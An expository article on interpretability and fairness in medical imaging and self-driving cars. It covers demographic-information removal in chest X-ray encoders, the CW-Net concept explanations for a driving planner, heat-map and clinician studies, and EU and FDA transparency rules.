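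A causal test would change only the trained model's representation of the attribute and compare the model's decisions for each group before and after. Removing a random direction from the activations would serve as a control, since any change to them may alter some decisions. The hardest part is changing only the attribute. For example, older patients have more heart disease, so removing the direction for age may also remove evidence of an enlarged heart. Editing the X-ray itself is even harder for race, because nobody knows which parts of the image to edit.

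### Auditing skin-lesion classifiers with altered images

In 2023, Alex DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions that look similar. They used generative networks to alter photographs of skin until a classifier's output changed, while keeping each altered image, called a counterfactual, as similar to the original as possible. Dermatologists then compared the versions that a classifier rated more and less likely to be cancer, and described the medically meaningful differences. The audit was not designed to test one suspected cue.

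Some differences were in the lesion's pigmentation, which dermatologists also use. Others were in the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which should not determine the diagnosis. These properties can vary with the patient's skin and the camera, so relying on them could produce different error rates for different groups. The audit identified possible causes, but an auditor would still have to measure each group's error rates to know whether anyone was harmed.

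This procedure is closer to a causal test than a probe is, because it shows how the classifier's own output changes with the image. But a generator may change several things at once. If it darkens a lesion and also reddens the skin around it, the auditor has to make each change separately to find out which one affected the output.

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, ophthalmology experts could hardly tell generated scans from real ones. This shows that the scans are plausible, but not which of the changes affected the classifier.

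### Removing demographic features

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested whether removing demographic information makes diagnosis fairer. They used two pretrained encoders, BiomedCLIP (a version of CLIP for biomedical images) and RAD-DINO (a DINO model for radiology). They used LEACE to remove age, race and sex together from the activations for 15,000 patients in CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset. They then trained small diagnostic networks on the original and the altered activations.

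LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while making their average the same for every group. No linear probe can then recover the group from the data used to fit LEACE, but a nonlinear probe may still do so. For example, if one group has the values −2 and 2 and another has −1 and 1, both averages are 0, but squaring the values separates the groups.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the diagnostic networks misclassified ill patients as healthy in each group than in the reference group. The reference group is patients aged 60–80 for age and White patients for race.

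| Group | BiomedCLIP: before → after | RAD-DINO: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 → 5.4 | 13.6 → 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 → 3.5 | 6.9 → 5.1 |
| Black patients | 9.5 → 4.4 | 10.6 → 9.6 |

The removal lowered the diagnostic AUC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. The improvement for young patients is the clearest result because it appeared in all three BiomedCLIP runs. The change for Black patients is uncertain because its confidence interval for BiomedCLIP included zero. For patients aged 80 and over, BiomedCLIP's gap went from −2.7 to +3.5 points, so a small advantage became a small disadvantage.

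RAD-DINO may have improved less because it retained more nonlinear demographic information. After the removal, a small nonlinear network could still recover sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO, and age with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for BiomedCLIP. The diagnostic networks were also nonlinear, so they could have used what remained. A control that removes the same number of random directions would help show how much of the improvement depends on removing demographic information.

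Kim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together, the diagnostic AUC fell by 0.026, but the gaps between age groups and between the sexes did not narrow. However, they measured gaps in AUC, which don't change if a model lowers every young patient's score by the same amount. Such a shift does change the number of missed diagnoses at a fixed threshold, which is what Askari and Golnari counted. The two studies also used different X-rays and removed different attributes, so both results may be correct.

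Developers can also try to prevent a network from learning demographic information. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that altering the training images made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

### Whether demographic information should be removed

Age is sometimes useful evidence. Suppose 10% of younger patients and 40% of older ones have a disease, and their X-rays show a sign that is three times as common in ill people as in healthy people. The probability of disease is then

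$$\frac{0.1 \times 3}{0.1 \times 3 + 0.9} = 25\%, \qquad \frac{0.4 \times 3}{0.4 \times 3 + 0.6} = 67\%$$

for a younger and an older patient respectively. If the two groups are equally large, a model that can't tell their ages apart gives both patients 50%. With a threshold of 40%, the model that uses age misses every ill younger patient with this sign. The model that ignores age finds them, but three quarters of the younger patients it flags are healthy, and its probabilities are wrong for both groups.

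Yang and colleagues found a similar conflict. When the task was to recognise X-rays with no disease, networks with smaller gaps between groups in missed diagnoses had larger gaps in how well their probabilities matched reality. The correlation between the two gaps ranged from −0.45 to −0.85, depending on the attribute that defined the groups. How to settle this conflict depends on how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm, which nobody can determine by looking inside a network.

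One argument for removing demographic information from a network is that the network may be used at hospitals other than the one where it was trained. A link between race and disease may reflect income or access to care, and may be different at another hospital. A network that learned the link in Boston could make worse errors elsewhere. Networks that encoded less demographic information had smaller gaps between groups in external tests, which supports this argument, at least for chest X-rays.

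The case against removal is strongest where an attribute is a direct cause of disease. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex and breast cancer, and argue that a model should then rely on the attribute as much as its true causal effect justifies. Where race stands in for other causes, such as poverty, they would leave the decision to those who deploy the model. Askari and Golnari also cite work by Eike Petersen and colleagues, who found that removing demographic information does not guarantee fair behaviour.

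Removing information about the group from a network doesn't correct wrong labels. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, many of that group's X-rays are wrongly labelled "healthy". A network can learn to associate the signs that the doctors overlooked with this label, even if it can't recognise the group. Its measured error rates may still look equal across groups, because the test labels can contain the same mistakes. An auditor would need better diagnoses, for example from follow-up examinations, to discover the problem.

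Developers could remove information about age and sex from the image's activations and supply the recorded values as separate inputs. A doctor could then see how much each input changes the diagnosis, and the hospital could adjust the inputs' weights for local patients. This would work only if the removal were nearly complete. With RAD-DINO, for instance, a nonlinear classifier could still infer sex from the image's activations and use it a second time.

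## Explanations in cars, clinics and law

An explanation can prevent harm only if somebody acts on it. For example, a safety driver might slow down sooner, or a doctor might reject a wrong diagnosis. Researchers have tested explanations in both settings, and lawmakers have begun to set rules for what developers must tell users.

### A car that has to plan with concepts

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which displays reasons for a self-driving car's decisions while it drives. Most of the researchers work at MIT or Motional, a self-driving car company. *Nature* published the final version on 2 September 2026.

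CW-Net explains the motion planner, the network that decides where the car goes next. The planner considers several possible trajectories, computes a reward for each and picks the one with the highest reward. Kenny and colleagues froze the planner's weights and removed its last layer, which had computed the reward. In its place they put a classifier for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and a new final stage that computes the reward from these concepts alone. If $s$ is the scene, $\tau$ a possible trajectory and $h$ the frozen part of the planner, then

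$$\hat{c}(\tau) = g\big(h(s, \tau)\big), \qquad r(\tau) = f\big(\hat{c}(\tau)\big), \qquad \tau^* = \arg\max_\tau r(\tau)$$

where $g$ is the concept classifier, $f$ the new final stage and $\tau^*$ the trajectory that the car follows. This is a concept bottleneck that ranks trajectories instead of classes.

Suppose the car can continue or brake, and the reward is the score for "keeping speed" minus twice the score for "approaching stopped vehicle". Continuing has scores of 1.0 and 0.8, so its reward is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6. Braking has scores of 0 and 0.1, so its reward is −0.2, and the car brakes. If the road is empty, the "approaching stopped vehicle" score for continuing should have been close to zero. With a score of 0.2, the reward would have been 0.6 and the car would have continued. The display still gives the true reason for the braking, although it describes the road incorrectly.

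MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that CW-Net was trained on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. CW-Net also learned to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that CW-Net's driving capability differs by less than 1% from that of leading driving algorithms. He works at Motional and is one of the paper's two senior authors.

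Tomov and MIT News both describe the explanations as causally faithful, because the final stage can use only the concepts. This is an advantage over a heat map or a written explanation that another program adds afterwards. But it doesn't guarantee that each score matches the concept it is named after. In the preprint, the concept classifier had an F1 score of only 0.31. If its precision and recall were equal, fewer than a third of the concepts it reported would have been present, and it would have missed more than two thirds of those that were. If the concepts are rare, this is still much better than guessing, since tossing a coin gives an F1 score of about 0.02 for a concept that is present in 1% of scenes.

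The scores can also leak, as in other concept bottlenecks, so the planner may use information that the display doesn't show.

### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues tested three situations on a private track, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. For the first, which involved parked cars, they used a variant in which the concept classifier ran alongside the planner and did not influence the driving. Unlike in the other two tests, the displayed concepts were therefore not guaranteed to match the actual reasons for the planner's decisions.

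In the second test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the cause. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped, which is good evidence against the driver's explanation. The experiment was easy to do once the display had given them a reason to try it. It doesn't show why the planner responded as if there were a stopped vehicle, which Tomov attributes to the planner's training data.

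The cyclist test is the most important for safety. The car stopped each time it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the display showed a low value for "close to cyclist", and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen trajectories that would have caused a collision, and that a backup system had stopped the car.

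The published accounts differ on what was wrong. According to MIT News, the developers had not properly configured the model to detect the cyclist. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to use cyclists as an input. Tomov also writes that the car detected the cyclist properly.

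In these experiments, a separate perception module turned the sensor data into a symbolic scene, a description of the objects around the car, and the planner worked from that rather than from pixels. CW-Net's concepts therefore explain planning but not object detection. A low value for "close to cyclist" could mean that the perception module missed the cyclist, that the planner ignored the cyclist, or that the concept classifier made a mistake. An engineer can look at the symbolic scene to check whether the perception module missed the cyclist, but would need other tools, such as attribution maps or tests with edited images, to find out why.

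Simpler tools might also have revealed the planner's fault. A check of its inputs would have shown that cyclists were missing, and a warning light could have come on for the driver whenever the backup system braked. CW-Net's advantage is that one display can draw attention to several kinds of fault, including some that nobody thought to build a warning for, but only if the fault affects one of the display's concepts.

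These tests provide direct evidence that an explanation changed what a driver did, which few interpretability studies offer. However, they covered only three situations and one type of planner, and Motional used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. The tests show that CW-Net can help people understand such gaps, but not how often it would with a planner ready for public roads.

### Predicting the car from recordings

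Larger groups took part in online studies. In one experiment, reported in the preprint, 120 participants rated how much they agreed with a wrong belief about the car's behaviour. Average agreement was 3.37 among people who saw the explanations and 5.46 among those who did not. These averages are not results of the published *Nature* paper, which relies on different experiments.

According to The Rundown, one published study compared nine experts from Motional with 30 other people. Another analysed the answers of 99 people and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This control is useful because a group given no additional information might do worse for that reason alone. The researchers report that the explanations improved people's predictions in both studies, including predictions about surprising events in the larger one.

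The larger study used recordings of a person driving on public roads in Las Vegas, so the concepts did not cause the car's movements in the videos. Part of the benefit may have come from labels that pointed out relevant things in the scene, such as a stopped vehicle ahead. Labels from an ordinary object detector would have been a good comparison, since they describe the scene but have no connection to the planner.

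Predicting a car's behaviour from a recording is also easier than intervening in traffic. The researchers acknowledge that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial display must not distract them. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in the two seconds a driver might spend reading a display. Nobody has yet shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. It may at first be more useful to engineers, who can study the concepts after a test drive.

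### Heat maps on chest X-rays

In radiology, the usual explanation is a heat map next to the diagnosis. If the map shows that the network relied on the wrong region, the doctor is supposed to doubt the diagnosis. For this to work, the maps for correct diagnoses should at least mark the disease.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Adriel Saporta and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists at locating findings. Grad-CAM generally did better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which are the ones a doctor might most need help with.

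*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports a similar gap. The researchers trained two models, the convolutional network DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on other NIH X-rays and on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from Stanford, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the radiologists' outline in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the ViT. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the outline in 88.8% of cases.

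The results varied greatly between findings. For DenseNet-121, the map's peak was in the right place for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but for only 5.3% of cases of thickened lining around the lungs (pleural thickening) in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is big and always in about the same place, so even a map that was the same for every patient could often locate it.

A map can miss the disease and still be useful if it looks different when the network is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a computer could use heat maps to identify errors. Their measure, anatomical enrichment, compares the attribution inside the chest region $R$ with the size of that region:

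$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside } R}{\text{share of the image that } R \text{ covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5. A map that spreads its attribution evenly has an $E$ of 1. A low value would suggest that the network relied on something outside the chest, such as a hospital's marker.

Depending on the network and the site, between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms. Chapagai and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well a score separates correct reports from false alarms, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. At the NIH, enrichment had an AUC of 0.484 for DenseNet-121 and 0.524 for the ViT. The network's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for reporting a finding, had AUCs of 0.646 and 0.660, respectively.

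Enrichment was informative for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, with an AUC of 0.618, but confidence was better there too, at 0.685. Much of the apparent difference between the hospitals came from the mix of findings. For each finding taken separately, the typical AUC for enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Two other attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, showed the same change between the hospitals for this network, so Grad-CAM alone did not cause it.

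The researchers then combined the scores, since a weak signal can still add to a stronger one. They fitted an error detector to part of the NIH data, using the network's confidence and whether its output stayed the same when they slightly altered the image. Adding enrichment did not help at any site, and the confidence intervals rule out an improvement in AUC of more than 0.011. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the AUC by 0.023.

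This happened because the relation between maps and errors was different in Hanoi. At the NIH, after accounting for the other scores, maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to accompany errors, so the detector learned to treat them as a sign of error. In Hanoi, they were more likely to accompany correct reports. A hospital that adopts such a detector would need its own labelled X-rays to learn which relation holds there. Even when Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with local labels, enrichment did not help it identify false alarms.

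Local labels made enrichment somewhat useful for detecting diseases that the networks had missed. At Stanford, enrichment raised the AUC for this task by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the ViT. A missed disease often produced a concentrated map and an output just below the threshold, so the network's confidence already captured much of the same information.

Confidence and enrichment differ considerably as guides to which reports to trust. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's reported findings were false alarms. Selecting the half with the highest confidence reduced that share to 42.1%, while selecting the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment in the same way slightly increased the share, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

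The Grad-CAM maps in this study had passed the randomisation test, so they depended on what the networks had learned, but they did not reveal errors. One reason is that in DenseNet-121, as in ResNet-50, a class activation map only shows how the class score is distributed over the image, even when that score is wrong. The map therefore isn't independent evidence about the diagnosis.

However, enrichment is a crude measure. A map that marks the wrong lung can score as high as one that marks the correct one, though a radiologist would notice the difference. The study therefore shows that this kind of automatic check fails, but only a test with doctors could show whether heat maps are useful to them.

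### Trials with clinicians

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran such a test in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). In a randomised online study, 457 US clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with breathing problems, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The AI predictions they saw came from either an ordinary model or a deliberately biased one. One biased version rated pneumonia as likely for all patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heat maps, which could have alerted them to the bias.

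Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about two points was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a 7.2-point improvement would not have made up for the 11.3-point loss.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They first worked alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The table shows how their accuracy changed compared with working alone, next to the results of Jabbour and colleagues:

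| Study | AI prediction only | AI prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Clinicians, biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |
| Neurosurgeons | +5.2 points | +6.0 points |

In all three rows, the prediction had a larger effect than the map. For the neurosurgeons, the map added 0.8 percentage points, or about seven more correct answers out of 875, which was not significant. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same scan again, which would make the map's contribution even less certain.

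Many studies in this area measure something other than accuracy. In one survey the review describes, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understandability and trust, but trust helps a patient only when the diagnosis is right. Another study compared counterfactual images with maps from LIME and LRP. Its 118 participants, who were not medical experts, understood the counterfactuals better and were more satisfied with them. The review rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, at low risk of bias.

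Written explanations may work better than heat maps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a preregistered experiment in which 101 physicians diagnosed radiology cases. One group worked alone. The other groups got a language model's diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that got the reasoning was the most accurate, scoring about 12% higher than the group that worked alone and about 7% higher than the group that got only the diagnosis.

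Unlike a heat map, a written argument gives a doctor specific statements to check against the image, such as that there is fluid around the lung. However, a language model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its diagnosis. The experiment shows that explanations can help doctors reach the right answer, but not that the explanations were faithful. If a model relies on a patient's age but writes about the lungs, a persuasive text could do more harm than a vague heat map.

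### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems about what the people who use them need to know and do. The Act does not require developers to explain how a network computes its outputs.

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first group is systems with uses the Act lists as sensitive, including some that identify people by their faces and those that select job applicants. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026 and those for products from August 2027. An amending law of 2026, the Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

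Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output, so a system without this ability can still comply.

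Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The Act mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but does not prescribe any. The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues showed this tendency, and heat maps did little to reduce it. A developer who supplies heat maps may therefore meet the wording of Article 14 without improving oversight.

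Developers must also prepare technical documentation for the authorities, describing the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it optimises. For a vision network, a developer could describe the architecture, the training data and the loss, but these descriptions would not show whether the network relies on hospital markers.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most of the listed uses but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a product. A patient whose X-ray was read by a regulated medical device would therefore usually not have this right under the Act.

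Self-driving cars mostly fall outside these duties because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's separate safety rules. Under the Act, the European Commission is to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adds to those rules. The AI Act alone does not require technology like CW-Net, but Tomov expects that such technology could become a requirement as regulators ask for more transparency.

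Evidence from radiology gives some support to rules that emphasise performance over internals. When Chapagai and colleagues moved DenseNet-121 from NIH to Stanford X-rays, the share of pulmonary edema cases (fluid in the lungs) it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The network could still rank the Stanford X-rays well, but its threshold no longer suited them. A hospital could find this problem by testing the network on a few hundred of its own labelled X-rays, and could probably fix it by changing the threshold. Requiring a heat map beside each diagnosis would not have helped, because the network reported almost no edema to explain.

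The cyclist test supports the opposite view. The car stopped for cyclists every time, so anyone who had measured only that would have approved it. Only information from inside the system revealed that the planner was unsafe. A record of which part of the car had applied the brakes would have been enough, even with no account of the network's features or circuits. Regulators can require such records without waiting for better interpretability methods.

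### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses disease from images. Its guidance on AI gives developers recommendations that are not legally binding.

In June 2024, the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the United Kingdom published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies recommend that developers communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. They treat explainability as one part of transparency, so developers can follow the principles even if nobody can explain a device's individual outputs. They also recommend designing this information around its users' needs.

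In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks applicants seeking approval for medical devices that use AI to describe the model's inputs, outputs and architecture, the data used to train and test it, and its performance in relevant groups of patients. The FDA also suggests a short summary for users, called a model card. The architecture is how the parts of a network are connected before training, so describing it doesn't explain what the network has learned.

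Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if the professionals can independently review the basis for those recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so the developer of an X-ray classifier can't avoid FDA regulation by adding an explanation.
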